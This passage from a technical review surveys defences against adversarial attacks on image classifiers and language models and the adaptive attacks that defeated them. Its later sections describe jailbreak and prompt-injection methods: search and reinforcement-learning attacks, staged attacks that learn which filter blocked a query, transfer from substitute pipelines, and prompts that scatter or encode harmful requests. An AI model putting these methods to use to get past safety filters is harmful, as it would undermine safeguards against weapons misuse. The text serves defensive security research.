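- The Odds are Odd, which adds noise to copies of the image and applies a statistical test to the scores, gained 31.9 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, its average gain was only 2.3 points.

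Rejection may help because a rejected image comes back without a class label, which leaves the attacker with less training data. On Fashion-MNIST, the exceptions were Buffer Zones and Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies a random series of transformations to each image. Barrage lost 15 points of ordinary accuracy there with six kinds of transformation. On CIFAR-10, a version with ten kinds lost more than 40 points and was usually easier to attack than the undefended network.

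Mahmood and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness does not automatically mean black-box robustness. This doesn't contradict the earlier inequality, which is about the best possible attacks, because their conclusion is about the attacks that researchers actually run.

They left out query-only attacks such as Square, reasoning that even slight randomness can disrupt them. Some defenders have tried to use that weakness.

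### Adding noise to every query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh random noise to each image before the classifier sees it. An attacker with score feedback normally compares the score of an image x with the score of a slightly changed copy, x + μu, where u is a random pattern and μ is the size of the probe. With the defence in place, the attacker is really comparing

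f(x + μu + νv₁) with f(x + νv₂)

where ν is the size of the defender's noise, and v₁ and v₂ are new random patterns. The defence works best when ν is much larger than μ.

In the linear classifier, a probe of size μ typically changes the score by 0.55μ, while the noise added to the two scores typically changes the difference between them by 0.78ν. With μ = 0.001 and ν = 0.02, the noise is about 28 times as large as the signal. The attacker would have to average about 800 repeats of each comparison to shrink the noise to the size of the signal. If they instead used a larger probe, with μ = 0.02, the noise would be only 1.4 times the signal without any repetition.

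The drawback of larger probes on a deep network is that they measure the slope over too wide an area. Qin and colleagues report that the failure rate of NES, the gradient-estimation attack, rose from 5.1% to 22.8% on ImageNet when the probe size went from 0.01 to 0.05. But a moderately larger probe can be enough to overcome the noise. When both noise and probe were 0.01 on CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed.

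Qin and colleagues then let the attacker tune the probe size and repeat each query up to ten times. With ν = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, Square still fooled the classifier on 88% of CIFAR-10 images and 90% of ImageNet images, compared with 98% and 100% without the defence. The defence worked much better against Bandits, the later gradient-estimation attack, whose success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97% to 52%. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on ImageNet.

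The defence was more useful on a model already trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks. The Square attack failed on 50% of CIFAR-10 images against this model alone, and on 73% when Qin and colleagues added noise with ν = 0.05. The noise lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 89.5% to 87.4%.

Repeated sampling helped some attacks but not others. In a separate test with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, sending every image ten times cut Square's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 12%. It raised NES's failure rate on ImageNet slightly, from 76% to 78%, because the repeats left fewer queries for taking steps. With ten times the budget, NES's failure rate fell to 69%.

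Qin and colleagues also prove theorems about gradient estimation, which set an upper limit on how far the attacker may still be from their goal after a given number of queries. More noise raises that limit, which helps to explain why noise slows attacks. But an attack can do better than its worst case, so the theorems don't guarantee that noise will slow it. A security guarantee would need a lower limit on the attacker's remaining distance.

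They also cover only attackers who see scores. Label-only attackers probably face some difficulty too, because noise makes the label vary between queries near the decision boundary, where those attackers send their probes. Again, larger probes or repeated queries would reduce the effect.

The noise does little against a **transfer attack**. A finished photograph that scores −0.55 on the linear classifier gets through easily, because the noise typically shifts its score by about 0.01. Qin and colleagues exclude transfer attacks, arguing that attackers can rarely get the target's training data. A white-box attacker can generate the same kind of noise and average over it, as Athalye and colleagues did with random resizing.

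### Returning misleading scores

Repeated sampling works because random errors cancel out. The Gradient Confusion Defense avoids this by using no randomness. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, leave the classifier unchanged but alter the probabilities it returns. For each image, the defence:

1. calculates the true gradient that an attacker would like to know;
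2. looks for a nearby set of probabilities that would suggest a very different direction;
3. makes sure that the most probable class stays the same.

The probabilities may change by up to 0.5 in total, counting both increases and decreases, although later adjustments can push the change above that. The defence does not reduce accuracy, and it makes each answer take about 15% longer.

Javeri and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 queries per image and again set ε = 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut Square's success rate from 99% to 31%, while a version of Random Noise Defense with ν = 0.01 left it at 81%. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network of a different design, the rate fell from 98% to 34%. An older score-distorting defence lowered it further, to 27%.

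This protection makes the probabilities customers receive less accurate. On ImageNet, the probabilities changed by a total of 0.58 on average, which is like moving 29 percentage points from one class to others. A marketplace that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have trouble relying on such scores.

Javeri and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. EOT, with ten repeats per query, succeeded 24% of the time, and an attack that reverses direction when it stops making progress succeeded 30% of the time. Both did worse than the plain Square attack, which succeeded 34% of the time, so these results are little evidence of what a good adaptive attack could do. EOT was unlikely to help because a defence without randomness gives the same answer to a repeated query, which wastes nine of the ten repeats.

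A simpler adaptive attack is to ignore the scores. The defence never changes the top label, so **a label-only attacker gets the same answers as if the defence weren't there**. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the label-only attack HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within ε = 0.031 for about 70% of images after 1,000 queries. That is more than twice Square's success rate against Gradient Confusion with the same number of queries and a larger perturbation budget, though the networks were different.

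Any defence that distorts scores but keeps the top label can be no more secure than returning the label alone, because an attacker can ignore the scores. A service whose customers don't need scores could get at least as much protection by withholding them, without the extra computation.

Javeri and colleagues mention label-only and transfer attacks but test neither. The defence doesn't change any labels, so an image that fools the classifier without the defence also fools it with the defence. Transfer and white-box attacks are therefore exactly as successful as before.

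### Language models

Language-model defences have gone through much the same cycle, doing well in tests and then failing against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of them, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or web page to divert an AI assistant from its user's task. Three change the prompt, three retrain the model, four add a separate filter, and two rely on information hidden from the attacker.

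The search attack uses a second language model to propose and improve attacks, with up to 800 queries per task. The table compares it with a fixed attack text on simulated office and travel tasks, using two models from 2025.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries when successful, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
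| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack even without a defence, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would produce high success rates against it too. PIGuard was relatively strong, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter in place, compared with 74% without it.

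The retrained models did no better. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which had a reported attack success rate of 2%. A reinforcement learning attack, in which the attacking model trains on its own successes and failures, succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

**Gradients matter much less for language models than for images.** An attacker can't change a word by 0.031, as they can a pixel value, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the answer. The standard gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 model runs each, or 256,000 runs, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack on just one of the 12 defences, an optimised safety prompt called RPO. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, while reinforcement learning, which needed no gradient,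 succeeded 98%. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

Human attackers did best. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios were also used to test the search attack. Each of the 29 had at least one participant who succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search attack ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

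Some defences did make individual attempts less likely to work. In one scenario, 11.1% of human submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, and adding MELON cut that to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker would probably fail with a handful of attempts but succeed with hundreds.

The attacks on MELON also show roughly how much it helps to keep a defence's design secret. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden, harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker was not told how MELON works, and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

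## How much protection does a secret inside the model give?

The noise defences described above draw new random numbers for every query. A defender can also make random choices once, before training, and build them into the model. These choices work like a secret key. An attacker who prepares adversarial examples in advance may know how the defence works but not which version of the model they will face. Some researchers have proved that such a secret protects against certain attackers, and others have built such secrets into working classifiers.

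### Splitting a decision among hidden classifiers

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, replace one classifier with many simpler ones, each trained on a different secret task. Suppose the marketplace sorts photographs into ten classes, including firearms, toys, cameras and bicycles. The defender:

1. tosses a coin for each class, which puts the class in group +1 or group −1;
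2. trains a binary classifier, which gives only two answers, to tell the groups apart;
3. repeats this with new coin tosses until there are M binary classifiers.

One classifier might learn to separate firearms and cameras from toys and bicycles, while another separates firearms and toys from cameras and bicycles. The results of the coin tosses form a code matrix, with a row for each class and a column for each classifier. The row for "firearm" lists the answers the M classifiers should give for a photograph of a firearm.

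For each photograph, the system collects the M answers and finds the row that differs from them in the fewest places. If the share of mismatches is below a threshold r, the system returns that row's class. Otherwise it abstains. The attacker succeeds only if the system returns a wrong class, so an abstention counts as a failed attack.

Any two rows agree in about half their places by chance. To get a rifle classified as a camera, the seller has to flip the outputs of nearly all the classifiers that put firearms and cameras in different groups and leave the other outputs unchanged, without knowing which classifiers are which.

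The security proof rests on an assumption about a single binary classifier that puts the true class and the attacker's target class in different groups. The attacker chooses a perturbation without querying this classifier, and δ is the probability, over the coin tosses for the other classes, that the perturbation fails to change its answer. Shi and colleagues assume that no perturbation within the budget can make δ negligible, meaning that δ may shrink as the number of classes N grows, but more slowly than any power of 1/N.

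If that is true, and r is less than δ/2, then

ε < exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

In this formula, ε is the attacker's probability of success, not the perturbation budget. The δ is halved because only about half of the classifiers' answers need to change, so on average at least Mδ/2 answers will not match the target's row.

With M = 500, δ = 0.3 and r = 0.05, the attacker should expect at least 75 mismatches but succeeds only with fewer than 25. The exponent is −2 × 500 × 0.1² = −10, so the attacker's chance of success for one target class is at most about 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000. A seller who would accept any of the nine wrong classes has up to nine times that chance, which is still only about 0.0004.

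The bound depends heavily on r. It rises to 8% at r = 0.1 and gives no guarantee at r = 0.15. But r also has to be higher than the binary classifiers' ordinary error rate, or the system will abstain on honest sellers' photographs, so the defence needs very accurate binary classifiers. According to Shi and colleagues, this makes the defence incompatible with the usual ways of training models to resist attacks, because such training would cause the binary classifiers to make more ordinary errors and need a larger r.

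### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only to attackers who send a single batch of queries, all chosen before any answers come back. NES, Square and HopSkipJump use earlier answers to choose later queries, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Even for a single batch, one step of the proof is weak. According to the proof, the answers reveal almost nothing about any one column of the matrix, because one classifier can affect the result only when an image is right at the threshold for abstaining. But the estimate of how rarely this happens treats the M answers as unrelated to any row. For a real photograph, the answers are close to the row for its class, because the classifiers learned to produce that row. If each of 500 classifiers independently has a 5% chance of getting a noisy photograph wrong, exactly 25 of them will do so about 8% of the time, which puts the photograph right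 at the threshold. An attacker could find such cases by sending copies of a photograph with many different amounts of noise. The theorem is therefore most convincing for an attacker who sends no queries.

The secret gives no protection against a white-box attacker, who can see the matrix and the classifiers' weights. The attacker therefore knows which answers to change and can follow the gradients of all 500 classifiers at once.

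Shi and colleagues tested the assumption about δ by training 40 binary classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacking them with perturbations computed on an ordinary ten-class network. For most pairs of classes, the attack failed often enough to support the assumption, but many images were vulnerable when the target was "frog". The researchers suspect that the networks learned to recognise frogs separately, whichever classes were grouped with them.

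A better attacker could replace the ordinary ten-class network with their own binary classifiers, trained on random groupings of the classes, and search for a perturbation that flips as many of them as possible, much as EOT averages over random image changes. There are only 511 ways to divide ten classes into two groups, so the attacker could train a version of every classifier the defender might be using. The assumption would have to hold against this attacker too, and is much more likely to with 1,000 classes than with ten.

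Shi and colleagues also tested an attack that the theorem doesn't cover, in which the attacker trains a substitute over ten rounds of queries. The defence did well when r was small, but the substitute was only a two-layer network and the attack took only one step along the substitute's gradient. A related defence without the secret did badly in Mahmood and colleagues' comparison of nine defences. It also gives each class a codeword and combines several networks, but it chooses codewords that are far apart instead of drawing them at random. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than no defence except when the attacker had only 1% of the training data.

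### Counting the queries an attacker needs

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries any attack would need. Their attacker has unlimited computing power, knows the task, the correct labels and the training algorithm, and can choose each query after seeing all the earlier answers. The only secrets are the training examples and any random numbers used in training. An attacker who also knew these could rebuild the classifier and would need no queries.

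After the last query, the attacker must choose a rule for changing every possible input by no more than the perturbation budget. The **query complexity** is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker find a rule at least half as successful as a white-box attacker's, for 99% of the training sets the defender might have drawn.

Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower limit on this number by counting. Suppose that no single rule works well enough against more than 2⁻⁴⁰ of the classifiers that training might have produced. An attacker who gets q yes-or-no answers can see at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Together, these rules work against at most 2^(q − 40) of the possible classifiers. To cover 99% of them, q has to be 40. In general,

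q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ) / P]

where P is the largest share of possible classifiers that any one rule works against, and κ is the attacker's permitted chance of failure. The more the classifiers' decision boundaries vary from one training set to another, the smaller P is and the more queries the attacker needs.

The same counting gives a lower limit when each answer reveals more. In this example, the limit would fall from 40 queries to 13 if each answer were one of ten labels, and to 3 if each answer were a score stored in 16 bits.

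The best case in the paper is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke place two classes on parallel lines and train the classifier on 2m points. Its border zigzags between the lines, and its shape in one place reveals almost nothing about its shape elsewhere. They prove that the number of queries an attacker needs to achieve a certain large share of the white-box attacker's success, rather than half, must grow at least in proportion to m. The theorem doesn't specify that share.

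If the defender separated the same two classes with a straight line, an attacker could recover the line with a few queries, no matter how many training points there were. The attacker could find two points on the line by binary search and draw the line through them.

The other case is a quadratic network, which has one hidden layer that squares its inputs and is trained to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in d dimensions. In an earlier experiment with d = 500, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet a white-box attacker could make it fail on about half of the points. The network's border is an ellipsoid that training could have turned in any direction, and a query-only attacker has to find out which. For a simplified version of the network's errors, Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to d. They only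 conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They suspect that about d² queries would be enough, because describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers.

### Why these limits may mean little in practice

A limit based on a logarithm grows very slowly. Głuch and Urbanke also prove, for a broad class of training algorithms, that more accurate classifiers need more queries to attack:

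q ≥ log₂[a / 3Ce]

Here e is the ordinary error rate, a is the error rate that a white-box attacker can cause, and C is larger when mistakes are concentrated on particular inputs. If C = 1, the limit is 64 queries when the ordinary error rate is 10⁻²⁰ and a white-box attacker succeeds half the time. It is three queries when the ordinary error rate is 5% and a white-box attacker always succeeds. A real attack might need thousands of queries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

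They also describe a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its ordinary error. The number of queries it is guaranteed to withstand is proportional to the distance between the classes, divided by the perturbation budget and by the square root of d, the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a guarantee against 100 queries would mean limiting the attacker to changes about 5,500 times smaller than the distance between classes, ignoring a constant factor.

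For ordinary deep networks, the query complexity may well be zero. Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of a network from different random starting weights, which count as a secret in Głuch and Urbanke's sense. Adversarial examples made on one copy usually fooled the other. Random weights alone give little protection if every version of the model makes similar mistakes. The practical defences below try to make the versions differ more.

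### Buffer Zones

Buffer Zones, the defence that did best in the comparison of nine, uses several networks, each with its own secret way of distorting the image. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the image by a fixed random matrix, adds a fixed random vector and resizes the result. Each network trains on images distorted in its own way. If the networks disagree, the system returns a null label to mark the image as suspicious.

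The networks tend to disagree on images that lie between two classes, which creates a "buffer zone" that the attacker has to push the image all the way across. An attack prepared on a substitute model is also less likely to fool every network, because each one distorts the attacker's changes differently.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results against the strongest attack tested, in which the attacker has all the training images and trains a substitute model on the system's outputs. An undefended network classifies 93% of ordinary images correctly.

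| Version | Secret distortions | Ordinary images classified correctly | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | Yes | 85% | 32% |
| Four networks | Yes | 81% | 14% |
| Eight networks | Yes | 76% | 7% |
| One network, rejects images if less than 95% confident | No | 86% | 23% |
| One network, rejects images if less than 99% confident | No | 79% | 11% |

The defences in the last two rows have no secret distortion but do about as well as those with one. On CIFAR-10, much of the protection therefore seems to come from refusing to classify doubtful images. Mahmood and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond to a single network's threshold by making adversarial examples that the substitute classifies with high confidence. They also report that the threshold gave only limited protection on Fashion-MNIST, where four networks with secret distortions kept the attack success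 rate to 11%.

The researchers assume that the attacker does not have white-box access. Matrix multiplication and resizing have ordinary gradients, so an attacker who learned the secrets could follow the gradient through all the networks at once. The attacker would still have to make every network give the same wrong answer, but would no longer have to guess how each one distorts the image.

Mahmood and colleagues also leave out label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump because these take many queries. That is a weak reason if the service doesn't limit queries, since HopSkipJump often needs only about 1,000 per image on undefended CIFAR-10 networks. Against Buffer Zones, the attacker could start from an image in another class and treat the null label as a failed step. The buffer would keep the final image further from the original, but neither these tests nor the later comparison of nine defences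 show how much further.

### Secret keys for images

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) uses a single network and scrambles its input with a key. One version cuts the image into small blocks and rearranges the colour values inside every block in the same secret order. A block of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours has 48 values. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) gives the number of possible orders for n positions as n!, which is about 10⁶¹ for 48 positions, far too many to try.

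The defender trains the network on images scrambled with a secret key, and the network works properly only with the right key. A scrambled image is very different from the original, so an attacker can't use BPDA by ignoring the scrambling when computing the gradient.

The best version, which encrypts half of the values in each block, reportedly kept 91.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent at ε = 0.031, compared with 92.30% on ordinary images. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 46.44%. The attacker in these tests knew the weights and the algorithm but had to guess the key. Even an attack that averaged across 30 guessed keys failed.

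Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, showed that an attacker with the weights doesn't need to guess. Their method, Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), has three steps:

1. Put a new, trainable network in front of the defended classifier, in place of the secret scrambling.
2. Keep the classifier's weights fixed and train the new network on ordinary labelled images until the two together give the right labels.
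3. Run a gradient attack on the combination, and use the resulting images against the real system.

The new network learns to supply the kind of input the classifier expects, without access to the key or anything computed with it. Against the version that rearranges the values, PBA cut accuracy from 96.98% to zero. Earlier attacks had been far less effective. Images made on other networks trained to resist attacks, with perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, had left 69% accuracy. Rusu and colleagues didn't attack the encrypted version, but PBA doesn't depend on how the scrambling works, so there is little reason to trust the 91.48%.

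Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence, LINAC, which is harder to bypass. For each image, LINAC trains a tiny network to predict a pixel's colour from its position. The training always starts from the same secret random seed and stops early. The classifier then receives the values inside this network instead of the colours. The seed is only 64 bits long. When they tested 100,000 wrong seeds, the classifier was right about 30% of the time on average and 57% at best, compared with 93% with the correct seed.

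Attacks that don't need the seed did much better. Adversarial examples made on ten LINAC models with other seeds reduced accuracy to 76%, but examples made on 23 models of several kinds reduced it to 37%, and PBA alone reduced it to 35%. Training on adversarial examples kept accuracy higher, at 47%, in Athalye and colleagues' tests with the same budget. LINAC also roughly doubles the computation, because preparing an image takes as much computation as running a large classifier.

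None of these tests covers the attacker that a public service would usually face. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees an answer computed with the correct key, and so do Rusu and colleagues. AprilPyone and Kiya's "black-box" attacker queries the model with a guessed key. But if the marketplace holds the key, it applies it to every upload, so the seller sees answers computed with the correct key.

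To an attacker who can only send queries, the key is a fixed part of the classifier. If the linear classifier from the earlier example rearranged the pixel values in a secret order before weighting them, it would still be a linear classifier, and a seller with score feedback could measure its weights just as easily. **A secret key can therefore protect better against someone who has stolen the weights than against a customer who can send unlimited queries.** If the key leaks, the defender has to retrain the network with a new one.

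### A random layer in optical hardware

A key stored on a computer can be stolen with the weights. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, avoid this by using a secret that even the defender doesn't know. They send part of the network's computation through an optical device, which shines light through a material that scatters it in a fixed but random way. The device turns an input x, made of ones and zeros, into

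|Ux|²

where U is a large matrix of random numbers that depends on the material. Nobody chose these numbers, and no file contains them. A thief who copies every file on the server still lacks one layer of the network.

The defender can't compute gradients through the device either. To train the layers before it, Cappelli and colleagues replace the missing gradient with a random mixture of the errors in the network's final answers, a method called direct feedback alignment. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, white-box attackers who knew everything except U had to use the same method or replace U with another random matrix. Under attack, the defended network was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the undefended one.

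An attacker with direct access to the device can estimate the secret matrix U by sending many inputs and measuring the outputs. Cappelli and colleagues report that for a matrix of 10,000 by 100,000, this takes 72 minutes with an error of 32%, or 19 hours with an error of 8%. The matrix in their white-box tests was smaller, at 512 by 8,000. If the time grows with size as they say, recovering that matrix would take about 12 seconds with the 32% error and about three minutes with the 8% error. The defender can switch to a new matrix by changing the wavelength of the light, and then need only retrain the final layers.

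Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) concede in *ROPUST* that hiding the matrix U protects less than training on adversarial examples does. They therefore combined the two by adding the device to nine networks already trained to resist attacks, and accuracy under attack rose for all nine. They also simulated an attacker who knows part of U. Robustness fell sharply once the attacker knew enough of it, but the best recovery method they tried did not recover that much, and the defended network remained more robust than the original.

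That test may overstate how well the defence works. The recovered matrix imitated the device's outputs well, even though its numbers differed from those in U, but the attacker used it only to compute gradients. An attacker could instead replace the whole optical layer with the recovered matrix, craft adversarial images against this copy of the network, and try them on the real system.

Query-only attackers don't need to know the matrix U, but the device also made their attacks less successful. With 15,000 queries per image, the strongest attack that Cappelli and colleagues tried succeeded on every image against the undefended network, but on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images against a simulated version of the device. When they removed parts of the defence one at a time, they found that this protection came from reducing the input to ones and zeros and then mixing it at random,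 which would work just as well if everyone knew U.

Resistance to transfer attacks came from the unusual training method, and a network trained that way without the device resisted them better than one with it. In the *ROPUST* tests, the defended networks resisted the Square attack better than the originals did, but so did a network with no device and no secret, whose ordinary final layer Cappelli and colleagues had retrained on unaltered images. They could not explain why.

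## How secure are separate filters around a language model?

The defences in the previous section hide a secret inside the classifier. Companies that run chatbots usually add protection outside the model instead. In the safeguard pipeline described earlier, the user receives the model's answer r to a prompt q only if

f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(r) < t_out

where f_in and f_out are the harm scores from the input and output filters, and t_in and t_out are thresholds that the developer chooses. Lower thresholds stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests, so an attack success rate means little without the filter's refusal rate.

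The filters are usually language models themselves, smaller than the one they protect so that the service stays fast and cheap. They make mistakes, and a query-only attacker can look for those mistakes just as the marketplace seller looks for errors in the photo classifier.

### The argument for layers

A successful prompt has to pass the input filter, get the model to answer, and produce an answer that passes the output filter. Security engineers call this kind of layering defence in depth. If one candidate wording in 1,000 gets past each layer, and the layers fail independently, then one in a billion gets past all three.

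That number applies only if the attacker has to solve all three problems at once. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped a prompt needs about 1,000 tries to get past the input filter, and can then keep what worked and move on to the model. Getting past all three layers this way takes about 3,000 tries. A combination lock with three dials has the same weakness if each dial clicks at the right number.

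A wording that fools one filter is also more likely to fool the other if the developer builds both from the same base model and trains them on the same examples. However, a change that gets an attack past one layer may make it fail at another. For example, a prompt strange enough to confuse the input filter may also confuse the language model, which then gives a useless answer.

### Attacking one component at a time

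McKenzie and colleagues tested the argument on pipelines built around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model. They set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. They acknowledge that this rate is far too high for most real services. It also favours the defender.

Several published filters did badly even against existing attacks. The best pipeline used Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers turned into a filter only by giving it instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had made from the same version of Gemma 2 specifically for filtering.

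The main test set, ClearHarm, contains requests that nobody could answer without giving information that might cause severe harm. The best existing attack, PAP, rewords requests using persuasion techniques. The researchers gave it 40 tries at each request and counted a success if any try produced a fully harmful answer. Its success rate against the Gemma 2 pipeline was 0%. PAP did better on a broader set of harmful requests, probably because many of those have innocent versions that a rewording can imitate.

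McKenzie and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack, STACK, which targets the components in stages. **When the attacker could tell which component had blocked a query, the success rate on ClearHarm rose from 0% to 71%.** Preparing the attack took 507 hours on an H100, an AI processor.

Without that information, the success rate was 33%. In this version, the attacker prepared the attack on a substitute pipeline and then transferred it to the target. The substitute's filters used a different model and simpler instructions than the target's. Preparation took only 15 processor-hours, partly because the attacker could see the substitute filters' scores, not just whether they had blocked something. The target received only the 40 rewordings of each request, so its operator would have had less to notice.

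The 33% is a little high for an attacker without access to the target's separate components. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising candidates by checking them against each component separately, though they argue that testing whole combinations would also work. The 71% is also on the high side, because it comes from the best of four finished attacks.

The filters still gave some protection, since PAP succeeded more often against Qwen3-14B alone than STACK did against the full pipeline. The additions STACK uses to defeat the filters also make the model's answers less useful. The output filters in these tests waited for the complete answer, and McKenzie and colleagues say their transfer attack would fail against a filter that checks the answer while the model is writing it. But such a filter may let the start of a harmful answer through before it reacts, and an attacker could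 piece together several such beginnings.

The researchers also found vulnerabilities in two commercial systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, by working on one component at a time. Opus 4's interface stated which component had blocked a query, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. Their advice to defenders follows from this:

- Make all refusals look alike, for instance by having the language model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request.
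- Run every query through all the stages, even after one has blocked it, so that response times reveal nothing.
- Don't release the filter or a close relative of it, either as open weights or as a separate moderation service.
- Build the filter from a private base model or train it on private data, so that it differs from anything an attacker could use as a substitute.

Uniform refusals and response times would stop the attack that reached 71%, but not the transfer attack, which never used differences in either. The developer would also have to pay for a full answer to every blocked prompt, and honest users couldn't tell whether rewording a question would help.

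### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its own pipeline to stop people from using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions. These are much more dangerous than a jailbreak that works on one question, because someone without expertise needs help with many steps of a weapons project and can't check the answers.

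The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Language models write thousands of examples of each kind, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. The developers train the filters on the results. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

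The output filter gives a new score after every token the model writes. The score predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways, and their results don't carry over from one to the other.

The prototype used filters made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six with about as much detail as the unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than a commercial service could accept.

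One submission to the contest looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error. The output filter had correctly flagged the response, but the system kept sending the attacker up to 128 more tokens.

The later version used filters made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and covered chemical weapons. It increased refusals on real Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without filters. The filters had not been trained on those kinds of attempts, but the attempts came from a fixed collection. Nasr and colleagues' results on 12 other defences show that success in such a test can be weak evidence of security against an adaptive attacker.

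### Why the filter should read the whole exchange

Further testing at Anthropic exposed a weakness in judging the prompt and the answer separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways in which harmful exchanges got through. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, so that the input filter didn't recognise it but the model could still put it together. An attacker could also use the prompt to set up a code, so that a harmful answer looked innocent to an output filter that hadn't received the prompt.

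Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

Their solution was an exchange filter, which scores the prompt by itself and then keeps scoring the whole conversation, including the prompt, as the answer grows. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and coded text is easier to detect when the filter scores it together with the key to the code.

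McKenzie and colleagues instead kept the prompt away from their pipeline's output filter, because a prompt that fools the input filter might also fool any other filter that receives it. Both concerns are reasonable. An output filter that doesn't see the prompt makes mistakes that are more independent of the input filter's, while an exchange filter has more information to judge from.

Anthropic compared the designs by again paying people to attack them, this time with eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The separate filters had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the exchange filter had 2 in 226,000. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange filter did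 so, and it took 100 hours.

The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The filters also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this made much difference. The evidence is stronger with two later systems that also read the whole exchange. Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate.

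| Filters | Model guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Computing cost, older filters = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
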